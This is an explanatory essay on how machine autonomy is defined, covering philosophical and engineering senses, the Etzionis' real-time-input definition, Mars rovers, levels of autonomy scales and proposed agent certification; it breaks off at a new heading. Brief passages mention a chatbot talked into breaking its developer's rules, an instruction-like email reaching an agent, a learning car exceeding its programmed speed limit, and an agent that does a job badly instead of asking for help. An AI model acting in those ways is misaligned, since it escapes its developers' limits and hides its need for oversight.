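# Definitions of machine autonomy

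## What "autonomous" means when said of a machine

Machine autonomy is, in the broadest sense, a machine's ability to do something without direction from someone else. People apply the word "autonomous" to self-driving cars, driverless trains, uncrewed ships and aircraft, some weapons and, more recently, software that handles email or writes code, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. An engineer who calls a vehicle autonomous usually means that nobody has to steer it. A philosopher who calls a person autonomous means that she lives by reasons and rules of her own, which is a much stronger claim. *Autonomy*, a short guide that the University of Queensland's law school published in 2020, traces much of the confusion in debates about regulation to this difference, because people who hold different views of autonomy misunderstand each other.

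### Self and law

The word "autonomous" comes from the Greek *autós*, "self", and *nómos*, "law", so an autonomous thing is literally one that gives itself its law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides self-rule into the capacity to rule oneself and independence, meaning that other people do not manipulate what a person thinks and chooses.

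Independence and self-rule can exist without each other. A wound-up clock runs untouched for a week, but no one would say that it governs itself. A surgeon who consults her colleagues before every operation relies on other people and still governs her own conduct. The encyclopedia treats the capacity for self-rule as the core of autonomy and suggests that independence may have no fixed meaning until we know which kinds self-rule requires.

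Engineers mostly use "autonomous" to mean independent of a human operator, without the sense of self-government. As the University of Queensland guide describes the engineering sense, a system is autonomous if it can perform a task without real-time interaction with an operator, even though designers and operators still set its goals and rules. Philosophers often distinguish freedom, which concerns whether one can act without hindrance, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the act are one's own. By that standard, much of what engineers call autonomy looks more like freedom of action.

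Philosophers disagree about how high the standard for autonomy should be. Kant's version, in which a rational will imposes the moral law on itself, is demanding. Many later accounts require competence (rational thought and self-control) and authenticity, which often means that a person has reflected on her desires and endorses them. The Queensland guide notes that even humans can fall short, as when illness or economic pressure undermines a patient's control over her own treatment, and it concluded in 2020 that technology was nowhere near meeting the standard. But the encyclopedia distinguishes basic autonomy, which any plausible account must grant to most adults, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains, so falling short of the ideal would not set a machine apart from most people.

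### Agents, states and supervisors

Engineers call a system an agent if it senses its environment and acts on it, whether or not it has intentions. The environment is everything outside the system that it can sense or affect. Computer scientists often treat an agent as a function from everything it has sensed so far to its next action, with goals that come from outside. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with the philosophical usage, which reserves the word for beings that have intentions and have deliberated about their own goals.

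Even the thin sense has no agreed boundary. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition. They also compare how two leading AI companies describe agents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The first description emphasizes independence and the second emphasizes self-direction, which are the two ideas in the Greek word.

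Internal state is whatever a system carries from one moment to the next that affects what it does, such as memory, settings or learned parameters. It is apparent when the same input produces different behavior on two occasions. A vending machine that already holds one coin responds to the next coin differently from an empty one because it keeps a running total. State includes more than a model of the world. Lassiter and Bent describe "reactive" agents, which follow condition-action rules and have no internal representation of their surroundings, and "deliberative" agents, which reason over such a representation. A reactive agent can still have state, such as a dial setting.

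Supervision means that a human watches a running system and can step in. Real-time human input is an instruction, correction or approval that someone gives while the system is running and that can change what it does next. A technician who watches a screen all night and touches nothing supervises without giving any input. A person can also give input without supervising, for example by sending a machine a new order by phone and never looking at what it is doing.

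### Automatic and autonomous

People often explain "autonomous" by contrast with "automatic". On this account, an automatic machine repeats a fixed course of action, while an autonomous one adapts its actions to circumstances. The essay *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes automation as the ability to carry out a task without deviation. Its example is the first steam-powered vehicles, which used pistons and cranks to drive the wheels and ran their course once started.

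Spiegel finds a similar contrast in the words themselves, since "automaton" has to do with self-movement and "autonomy" with law. An automaton moves by itself but follows a program that comes from outside, while a strictly autonomous being prescribes the rules it acts on. Some philosophers, including Julian Nida-Rümelin and Markus Gabriel, object to the engineers' usage because they think it blurs this distinction.

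The simplest definition of autonomy cannot distinguish autonomous machines from automatic ones. If "autonomous" only means acting without an operator's intervention, then automatic machines are autonomous too, because nobody intervenes in those either. *Artificial Intelligence* makes this objection. Some authors try to avoid the problem by breaking a machine into functions and asking which of them run without a human. This shows more precisely where the human is absent, but it still defines autonomy only by that absence.

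A stronger definition, which the same essay quotes, requires a system to "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals", drawing on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The steam engine fails that test, but the definition depends on some notion of intelligence, which the essay calls slippery. Selection alone is also an easy requirement to meet. Tax software, which the essay uses as an example for a different purpose, selects in a sense, because it applies one set of rules if the user clicks "married" and another if she does not. But programmers fixed the options in advance, and a human has to rewrite them when the tax code changes. Anyone who wants to keep tax software out of the autonomous class has to require that a system compose new options or revise its rules, and then say how much of either is enough.

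Spiegel concludes that there is no absolute line between learning algorithms and a coffee machine, although the algorithms run more independently of their programmers. That seems right about independence, but there could still be a sharper line elsewhere, for instance between machines with goals of their own and machines without them.

### Autonomous from whom, in what, and how far

A claim that a machine is autonomous is incomplete unless it specifies from whom the machine is autonomous, in which task, and to what degree. Some of the confusion about the word comes from treating it as a plain property, like "heavy". The University of Queensland guide makes all three points, mostly using aircraft as examples. A car that parks itself but otherwise needs a person to drive it illustrates them just as well.

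When a car backs itself into a space, its software turns the wheel instead of the driver, so in that respect the car is autonomous from the driver. It is not autonomous from the manufacturer's engineers, who wrote the parking routine and decided how close to the curb the car should park. The driver is still involved too, since she chose the space and pressed the button. Because so much depends on what a particular human does, the guide argues that nobody can identify an autonomous system from its technical features alone. (The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi built a theory of autonomy on relations of this kind.) The argument fits autonomy as independence better than autonomy as self-government. Whether a system controls its own internal state seems to be a fact about how the system works, so an author who defines autonomy that way has less need to name a second party.

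The second blank is the task. The car is autonomous only in parking. An aircraft can be autonomous in more tasks. A simple autopilot holds course and altitude, a better one plots a route around obstacles, and some systems can land the plane, but people still refuel it. No single added task makes the plane an autonomous aircraft. People can agree to use that phrase for a plane that taxis, takes off, navigates and lands by itself, and laws on autonomous machines need a similar convention, but "autonomous aircraft" is then shorthand for "autonomous in the functions we consider critical". People, too, can be autonomous in some things and not in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous persons in general but, on some views, not autonomous about smoking.

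The degree of autonomy is the hardest part to specify, because there are at least two ways to measure it. One is how often a human has to intervene. By that measure, a car that needs the driver to work the pedals throughout a maneuver is less autonomous than one that needs a single press of a button. The other is the level of the instructions. An aircraft that can be told to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane is more autonomous than one whose pilot must specify coordinates, altitudes and air speeds. The two measures can rank machines differently, so a comparison has to specify which one it uses. For example, a car that follows five hundred steering commands loaded the night before needs no intervention during the trip, but it needs very detailed instructions beforehand. A car whose passenger changes the destination every five minutes needs constant intervention, but only high-level instructions.

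### Four conditions

Definitions of machine autonomy use one or more of four conditions. A machine has operational independence if it acts without real-time human input. It has control of its internal state if its next state depends on its earlier state and not only on outside inputs. It has goal autonomy if it has goals of its own. It has self-maintenance if its own processes keep it in existence. The first condition comes from the idea of independence, and the other three are attempts to say what self-government could mean for something that is not a person.

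### Six machines

Six machines that differ widely in what they do and what people do around them are useful test cases for these conditions.

A thermostat turns a heater on when the room gets colder than a set temperature and off when the room gets warmer. In the older mechanical kind, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools, because the metals shrink at different rates, and the bend closes an electrical contact. Once somebody sets the dial, the occupants mostly ignore it, though they can turn it whenever they like.

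A common type of anti-personnel land mine lies in the ground until its victim puts enough weight on it to set off the charge. Once soldiers have laid and armed it, nobody needs to watch it, and usually nobody can deactivate it from a distance. It may stay live for decades.

A robot vacuum cleaner drives around a floor, detects walls and stairs with its sensors and, in many models, builds a map to plan its route. When the battery runs low, it returns to its dock to recharge. The owner starts it or sets a schedule, and can be out of the house while it cleans. The owner also empties the bin and frees the machine when a cable gets caught in it.

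A driverless taxi carries passengers on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Its software combines data from cameras and other sensors, predicts how nearby traffic will move, and sets the route, lane and speed. The passenger picks the destination. Staff at a remote center can typically look through the car's cameras and offer guidance when the software cannot interpret a scene, such as an improvised roadblock. Other workers clean, charge and repair the fleet.

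A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to a developer's files and tools. The developer describes a task, and the agent reads code, edits it, runs the tests and uses the results to try again. The version discussed here stops before certain steps, such as deleting files or installing a package, and waits for the developer to approve or refuse them. She can interrupt at any point, and many such agents let her waive approval for whole classes of commands.

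The last machine is a personal AI agent, with OpenAI's Dots as the example. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them on December 2 to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user gives it access to. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, so it keeps working between chats, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. A user can give it a standing assignment, such as checking apartment listings against a budget and a list of must-haves. OpenAI also advertises that Dots can help before anyone asks. In one example from the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks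 the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing dots*, has sections headed "Dots can work on their own" and "You're always in control". What the human does varies with the task. According to OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot*, users can choose what a Dot may do on its own, review its work, change its direction and pause it at any time. Keverenge adds that a profile page lists what the Dot is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, and that users can remove tasks there. Between conversations a Dot can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, but Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, describes this background research as read-only, so the Dot cannot change anything. Users approve every purchase, and the payment service that Dots use, described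 in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), requires a security check each time and never gives the agent the user's actual card details.

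## Acting without real-time human input, as Etzioni and Etzioni define it

In a series of articles on the law and ethics of AI in 2016, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni defined a computer as autonomous if it can follow a complex algorithm, respond to "environmental inputs" as it does so, and work "independently of real-time human input". *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) describes driverless cars in almost the same words, since they decide when to change speed and how much distance to keep from other cars.

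The definition requires a machine to use an algorithm, respond to its surroundings, and act without real-time human input. Thermostats and land mines are good tests of it, because few people would call a thermostat autonomous, while many object to land mines precisely because they act with nobody in charge.

### A complex algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. The requirement that a computer follow one excludes hammers and other hand tools, as well as machines whose parts simply react to a physical force. The older kind of thermostat has no computer, and the rule it could be described as following has a single step: "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heater". The same is true of an ordinary land mine, which has no computer and could be described as following a one-step rule.

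The definition sets no threshold for "complex". A digital thermostat that runs the one-step rule on a chip is a computer following an algorithm, though presumably too simple a one. The Nest thermostat probably qualifies. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) write in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* that it observes a household's preferences for a week, then uses a motion sensor to tell whether anyone is home and saves energy when the house is empty. But all of these thermostats heat the room while nobody attends to them, and it is not obvious why their differences in complexity should matter to autonomy.

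Oren Etzioni (2017) later called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal" in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, meaning that something can have either one without the other. One of his examples was computer viruses, which are not intelligent but are dangerous because they copy themselves from machine to machine on their own.

Definitions of autonomous weapons tend not to require complexity. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out that this standard includes purely mechanical weapons and even land mines, and they consider it too broad for most purposes. But anyone worried about the harm a machine may do while nobody is watching has little reason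 to exempt simple weapons.

### Environmental inputs

A wound-up clock fails the requirement to respond to environmental inputs because it runs the same way whatever happens around it. A thermostat meets the requirement by reacting to air temperature, and a land mine meets it by reacting to weight, so one sensor and one reaction seem to be enough.

People are part of a machine's environment too. An anti-personnel mine usually goes off because a person steps on it, and a driverless taxi brakes when a pedestrian steps off the curb. In both cases, a person changes what the machine does in real time. If these events counted as human input, the mine and the taxi would stop being autonomous at the moments when their autonomy matters most. "Human input" therefore has to mean only what a person directs at the machine to guide it.

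Human input is usually, but not always, easy to tell apart from the environment. A police officer who holds up a hand in front of a taxi is both an obstacle and a person giving an order. An email in the inbox of someone who uses a Dot, OpenAI's personal agent, is part of the agent's environment, but it may contain a sentence that reads like an instruction.

### Independence from the person

"Independently" could mean that a machine does not need human input, or that human input does not affect it. A thermostat is independent only in the first sense, because a person can still change its setting, while an armed land mine is usually independent in both.

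Automatic emergency brakes show how much these meanings differ. They stop a car when its sensors detect a danger, without waiting for the driver. Etzioni and Etzioni report that drivers complain of false alarms, and of brakes that force the car straight ahead when the driver is trying to steer elsewhere. In such a case, the driver is giving input the whole time, but the car does not act on it.

The Etzionis sometimes use "autonomous" to mean that a machine needs no human input, and sometimes to mean that human input has no effect on it. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, another of their 2016 articles, they write that no AI system should be "completely autonomous", because people should always be able to switch it off. This reasoning requires the second meaning, since a machine that needs no input can still have an off switch. The Department of Defense uses the first,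 weaker meaning, and explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. That meaning is more useful for present machines, because driverless taxis and personal agents both accept interruptions.

By the weaker meaning, the thermostat is independent except when someone is turning the dial, and the mine is independent for as long as it lies in the ground. The definition excludes them only by specifying a "computer" and a "complex algorithm." A mine that used a chip to analyze footsteps before detonating would probably meet the whole definition.

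### Going beyond the programmers' guidelines

Near the start of *Keeping AI Legal*, before they mention real-time input, Etzioni and Etzioni describe smart machines as autonomous because the machines make many decisions "well beyond the guidelines their programmers provided". This differs from acting without real-time input. A robot vacuum that cleans an empty house exactly as its programmers intended has no real-time input, yet it stays within its guidelines. A chatbot that breaks its developer's rules because a user talked it into it exceeds its guidelines as a result of real-time input.

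"Beyond" is also ambiguous, because a machine can go beyond its guidelines either by breaking them or by handling a case they don't cover. For example, a car might work out how much to slow down on a slick road although no instruction mentions slick roads. Etzioni and Etzioni include both senses, since they add that smart machines may "deviate or act against" what the programmers installed.

A learning system can follow its algorithm and still break its guidelines, because part of its program is a procedure for changing other parts. Suppose programmers give a car a top speed of 65 miles per hour, the legal limit, and a learning rule that each day moves the top speed one tenth of the way toward the average speed of the surrounding traffic. If the traffic averages 75, the car's top speed is 66 after one day, 66.9 after two, and a little over 70 after a week. The car has followed its algorithm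 at every step, yet it can now drive about 5 miles per hour faster than the limit its programmers entered.

Whether the car has exceeded its guidelines depends on what the guidelines are. If they are its initial settings, it has. If they include the learning rule, it hasn't, because the rule produces this result. If they are whatever the programmers wanted, it probably has, but so has a pocket calculator with a bug, and nobody would call the calculator autonomous for that reason. Etzioni and Etzioni seem to mean the initial settings, since they describe learning systems as straying from the guidelines that programmers "initially gave". On that reading, their two senses of autonomy are compatible, but exceeding the guidelines is optional, because the programmers could cap the car's top speed at 65 and it could go on learning without ever speeding.

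Etzioni and Etzioni give weak real-world evidence for machines that break guidelines. For the claim that cars may learn to speed from other drivers, they cite a 2014 BBC story headlined "Google's Driverless Cars Designed to Exceed Speed Limit". If engineers designed the cars to speed, the cars broke traffic law but followed their guidelines. The 2017 article mentions that a Tesla in a fatal crash was going nine miles per hour over the limit, but gives no evidence that it had learned to speed. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* uses emergency brakes as an example right after describing machines that defy their programmers. But a brake that stops for a false alarm overrides the driver, and its programmers may have foreseen that.

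*Keeping AI Legal* describes a thought experiment in which a bank orders loan software that must not use race or any stand-in for it, such as zip code. Three years later, rejected Black applicants show in court that the bank approved white applicants whose credit scores were no better. The program could have started discriminating without anyone telling it to, after learning from the data that race predicts other things, such as class and education.

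Etzioni and Etzioni conclude that nobody can test and certify a self-driving car before it goes on the road, because its guidance system will change as it drives. This conclusion applies only to systems that keep learning in use. Developers can instead train a system and freeze its settings before release. Such a system may still do things its programmers never considered, but it does not keep changing with use.

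Lundgren and Wood give a legal reason for excluding learning from the definition of an autonomous weapon. They argue that a weapon that could alter its own program in the field almost certainly could not pass legally required testing, so requiring such learning by definition would settle the debate about these weapons in advance.

### A scale from hammers to weapons

In 2017 Etzioni and Etzioni treated autonomy as a matter of degree, "a variable that exists along a continuum". A hammer has none, because outside forces fully explain what it does. If it misses the nail, the cause is the carpenter's inexperience or poor eyesight. A rudimentary GPS has a very small amount, because it compares several routes and recommends one. Its choice still depends on a criterion that people programmed into it, such as the shortest distance. A GPS that detects a traffic jam during the trip and reroutes the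 driver has a significant amount. It has many guidelines, some of which conflict, and it draws conclusions from information it collects along the way.

Etzioni and Etzioni disagree with people who think a weapon has full autonomy if it picks its own targets and nobody can abort its mission. They argue that a human set the mission and programmed the weapon to choose.

Real-time human input does not explain this ranking. Both GPS devices need only a destination from the driver. The rerouting device ranks higher because it responds to more of its surroundings and weighs more considerations. The weapon falls short of full autonomy because people gave it its goal. The scale comes with no explanation of how to combine these factors, so it works better as a set of illustrations than as a measure. Engineers' numbered levels of autonomy, by contrast, are mostly about what the human does. *Autonomous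 Systems* (2018) introduces the concept with a similar series, from a thermostat through a train shuttle and two game-playing robots to a self-driving car. It breaks autonomy into perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation, none of which is the absence of a human.

The simple GPS, at the bottom of the scale, also poses a problem. The programmer's algorithm, the map and the driver's request all come from outside it, and together they seem to explain its recommendation as fully as the carpenter explains the hammer's miss. A colleague who read a draft of the 2017 article raised a similar objection to smart machines in general. He argued that one could say a missile changed course because a gust of wind "decided" to change direction, but the decision would be an illusion. Etzioni and Etzioni reply that autonomy comes in degrees, which does not explain what the GPS has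 that the missile in the wind lacks. The natural answer is that the GPS compares alternatives before it recommends one. That may well be right, but it makes autonomy depend on what happens inside the machine rather than on whether a person intervenes.

In his lecture, Oren Etzioni applied a stricter standard to AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He argued that AlphaGo was intelligent in a narrow way but not autonomous, because it could choose only its moves and could not decide to play a different game. He called his seven-year-old, who can cross the street, more autonomous than any AI system.

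By the 2016 definition, AlphaGo was autonomous because it followed a very complex algorithm, responded to its opponent's moves and had nobody telling it where to play. In the lecture, Etzioni seems to have used one standard for AlphaGo and another for a computer virus. He asked how wide a range of things AlphaGo could choose among. A virus may do little except copy itself, so it can't qualify as autonomous on that basis. It qualifies because it spreads without anyone's direction, which is the older idea of independence.

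In their 2017 article, Etzioni and Etzioni also object to the word "autonomous". They argue that people in liberal democracies associate it with liberty, self-government and individual rights, and that bioethicists treat a patient's autonomy as the leading principle of care. Calling a car autonomous may therefore suggest that it would be wrong to override it. But Etzioni and Etzioni regard cars as unfeeling tools, and would treat a car that keeps speeding as a malfunctioning one. They write that we would be horrified if someone rewired an autonomous person's brain, but that nobody should mind if someone reprograms a car that is causing harm.

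The warning about the associations of the word "autonomy" seems sound, but it is not an objection to the definition, because acting without real-time human input does not imply a right to be left alone. It is also odd to call a car that learned to speed "malfunctioning" if its learning rule worked exactly as written.

### Instructions given in advance

The weakest point of the definition is the word "real-time", because it excludes any human input given before the machine starts, whether through its program, its training or its instructions for the day.

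It is hard to define autonomy without a time restriction such as "real-time". In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) define autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task "without human input". No machine could meet that definition literally, since somebody has to build it and switch it on. They later describe an autonomous system as one that works on its own "once activated", which limits the requirement to the time after activation. Lundgren and Wood use "contemporaneous" instead of "real-time" and state that a human deployer sets the broader goal.

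Because the definition excludes only real-time human input, a machine can qualify even if people decided almost everything beforehand. A developer can tell a coding agent to fix the login bug, or she can give it three pages that name every file and every change. If she then leaves it alone, the agent works without real-time input in both cases, although the three pages leave it very little to decide. People can also shape a machine's behavior beforehand through training, without giving it explicit rules. Etzioni and Etzioni mention an early driverless vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University that could navigate a highway after two or three minutes of training from a human driver.

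Mars rovers run on instructions from the day before. A signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to reach a rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so nobody can steer one live. *The Cyborg Astrobiologist* reports that Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, received practically all their commands for a Martian day, tens or hundreds of them, before waking up. By July 2004 the team on Earth needed four to five hours to prepare a day's sequence, down from 17 at the start of the mission. The paper calls this a highly significant degree of autonomy. *Field geology with a wearable computer* makes the same judgment but notes that a large team of roboticists and geologists chooses the targets and commands every day.

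JPL's *Mars in a Minute* (2012), a video from the NASA laboratory that operates the rovers, describes two kinds of driving command. On tricky terrain, drivers send exact moves, such as "Drive forward 5 meters", and the rover turns its wheels enough times to cover that distance. Where the ground looks safe, they can name a rock and let the rover find its own way there. The rover then uses two cameras to build a three-dimensional view, maps the hazards and plots the safest route.

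Neither drive involves real-time input, but with exact moves, people settled the whole course before the drive began. If its wheels slip in sand, a rover that only counts wheel turns will stop short of five meters and go on to the next command. That drive still satisfies any definition that requires only the absence of real-time input, such as the basic engineering sense in the University of Queensland guide. The Etzionis' longer definition has the advantage of excluding it, because the rover is not responding to its environment.

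The advantage is small, though, because if engineers add a single check, such as "stop if the rover tilts more than 20 degrees", the rover responds to its environment about as much as a thermostat does. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports a stricter test from Johnson and Verdicchio, who in 2017 called a computational artifact automated if its execution is entirely established in advance, and autonomous if inputs from the environment determine its course in real time. By that test, a rover following exact moves is automated and a rover finding its way to a rock is autonomous. The rover with the tilt check is still hard to classify, because the engineers established both possible courses in advance and the ground determined which one it took. *The Start Button Problem* raises a different concern, that a car factory whose robots work around a missing part would count as autonomous, although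 making cars is the only purpose anyone programmed into it.

Rovers also show that a claim of operational independence needs to state the period it covers. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) reports that Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has driven about 90 percent of its distance autonomously. But it has driven only hundreds of meters at a time without human involvement from Earth, and its onboard system does not adapt in real time to fundamentally new conditions. When Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, the team on Earth needed 39 Martian days of analysis, planning and commands to free it. A rover gets no human input during a single drive, but people keep changing what the running machine does next over the whole mission. Those changes count as real-time input by the definition used here, even though they come slowly.

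Human planners normally mark out the Perseverance rover's route with waypoints no more than about 100 meters apart. For two drives in December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints instead, using orbital images and data on the slope of the terrain, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified over 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10. The rover's own software still chose among possible paths, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows for the longer drive.

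The rover received its commands in advance, as before, so by the Etzionis' definition it was no more autonomous than on any other day. Humans did less of the planning, but that planning came before the drive, when input doesn't count. The definition reflects the change only if we treat the planning model on Earth and the rover on Mars as a single system. The engineers' check then comes in the middle of that system's work, which makes it a real-time approval.

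Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, asks whether people can "stand outside of real time" and authorize a machine's actions in advance. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. She proposes something similar for weapons that act too fast for a person to follow, and for machines, such as slow undersea vehicles, that do so little for so long that human attention lapses. Commanders would first study the system in simulations, slowed down or sped up to a pace people can follow. Devitt leaves open whether such systems are predictable enough for this to work. If they are, a human could command a machine, and be responsible for it, without giving it any real-time input.

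### Direction, monitoring and control

*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) reviewed the literature and found that some definitions of autonomy exclude continuous human involvement, others exclude direct human involvement, and others exclude all human input. A driverless taxi that gets help from remote staff at an improvised roadblock has direct human involvement while they are helping, but not continuous involvement.

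In *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, an essay on autonomous weapons, Scherer (2016) divides the human role into direction, monitoring and control. Direction is the extent to which people specify how a system will operate, from its initial design and programming to battlefield orders. Monitoring is observing the system and collecting information about it. Control is the ability to intervene in real time, for example by steering the system or shutting it down.

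A Predator drone will not take off, select a target or fire without direct human input, and operators watch it by live video and fly it remotely through every critical phase. If the radio link fails, the drone circles or returns to base by itself until the link is back. It is then acting without real-time human input, so losing the link may make it autonomous by the Etzionis' definition.

Control happens in real time by definition, while direction can come years before a machine acts or while it is working. The Etzionis' definition therefore excludes control and direction during the work, but allows any amount of direction beforehand. Scherer counts direction given beforehand against autonomy. He argues that a weapon has no more autonomy than a decades-old technology, the fire-and-forget missile, if people have fixed its target, timing and method of attack and it can't alter them. By his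 standard, a rover that is told exactly how to move has little autonomy, even when it is on another planet.

The table applies these distinctions to things that people do around machines. The middle column gives the closest of Scherer's terms.

| What a person does | Closest term in Scherer | Real-time input? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a taxi's driving software | Direction | No |
| Sends a rover its commands for the day | Direction | No, for that day's drive |
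| Changes a taxi's destination during the trip | Direction and control | Yes |
| Approves a coding agent's request to install a package | Direction and control | Yes |
| Pauses a personal agent in the middle of a task | Control | Yes |
| Watches a taxi's cameras and does nothing | Monitoring | No |
| Steps on a land mine | None | No |

Approving a step and stopping a machine are both real-time input, but they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a developer has gone home, a coding agent that needs her approval will wait, possibly all night, while one that she can only interrupt will keep working.

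She can also approve a whole class of commands before she leaves, instead of approving each one. The agent will then run those commands without real-time input, so it is more autonomous by the Etzionis' definition, though it still acts with her explicit permission.

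## Levels and measurements of human involvement

In 1978, the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of the ways an operator and a computer could share a job. They were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. Approving a machine's actions and being able to stop them are neighboring steps on the scale.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human makes every decision |
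| 2 | The computer lists options |
| 3 | The computer lists options and recommends one |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, which the human may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the human in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterward |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports if the human asks |
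| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports if it judges that the human should know |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all |

At level 5 the computer acts only if the operator approves, and at level 6 the operator has a chance to stop the action. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterward. Nobody guides the computer during the job at any of these three levels, so they have the same operational independence. At level 10 the computer also chooses whether to act, which has more to do with goals than with the operator's absence. The scale therefore measures different things at different levels, although its numbering from 1 to 10 suggests a single increasing quantity. The Etzionis' continuum from hammers to weapons also changes what it measures.

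The 1978 scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels of its own and matches them to ranges on that scale.

### Who watches the road

The best-known levels are for cars. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, first published in 2014. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) identifies three things that separate the levels: how much of the driving the system does, who takes over when it can't continue, and whether it works only in certain conditions.

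At level 0 the driver does all of the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both. A level 3 system does all of the driving under certain conditions, such as slow highway traffic, but a person has to take over when the system alerts them. With a level 4 system nobody has to take over, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A level 5 system can also drive anywhere a human could.

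The important change comes between levels 2 and 3, when responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the system. A level 2 car may steer and brake by itself for an hour, but the driver still has to watch the road and step in without being prompted. At level 3, she may look away until the system alerts her to take over. A passenger couldn't tell the two cars apart on an uneventful trip. The UK's legal test for self-driving vehicles also depends on whether a person is monitoring the car.

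J3016 is a technical standard, so a car's level does not determine who is liable for a crash. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, regardless of how drivers use it. SAE advises against calling these systems "autonomous", partly because a car that follows its programming and its user's commands does not govern itself.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. It names its five levels after the user's role and leaves out the task, because an AI agent, unlike a car, may have to do tasks as different as writing code and booking a flight. The paper illustrates the levels using the same agent, with the same model and tools, and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the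 United States.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarizes on request | User invokes or approves each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work | Either side can hand over control |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which literature to explore | Ways to give detailed feedback |
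| L4 | Approver | The agent stops for logins and to confirm the report's format | Approval of consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Emergency off switch |

The model stays the same from L1 to L5, so the example supports the paper's main claim that autonomy is a design decision and not an automatic result of capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent that can use only a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for companies, with levels that depend on how much accountability an organization is willing to accept for an agent's actions.

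Feng and colleagues' framework is limited as a scale of operational independence because it measures autonomy relative to whoever made the request, and this "user" can be another AI system. A coding agent that does only what a second agent tells it to do is at L1, even if no human has given either of them any input for a week.

The other is a gap between L4 and L5. An L4 agent asks the user for input when it is stuck or needs approval, while a user can intervene in an L5 agent's work only by switching it off. Many current agents never need input but will change course if the user tells them to, and no level describes that combination.

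Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that edits databases, the certificate would lapse until the certifier had reviewed the change.

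In the proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as L5 if its score reaches a chosen threshold. If its score does not reach it, a standby user gives the agent approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

The result of this test depends partly on the agent's capability. An agent might fix easy bugs alone and need advice on hard ones, so it would rate L5 on one benchmark and L3 on another with no change to its design. More worryingly, an agent that fails without advice may carry on and do the job badly instead of asking for help. To certify that an agent will go no higher than L3, a certifier has to check that it consults people, and a low score when it works alone is no evidence that it does.

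### One level for many tasks

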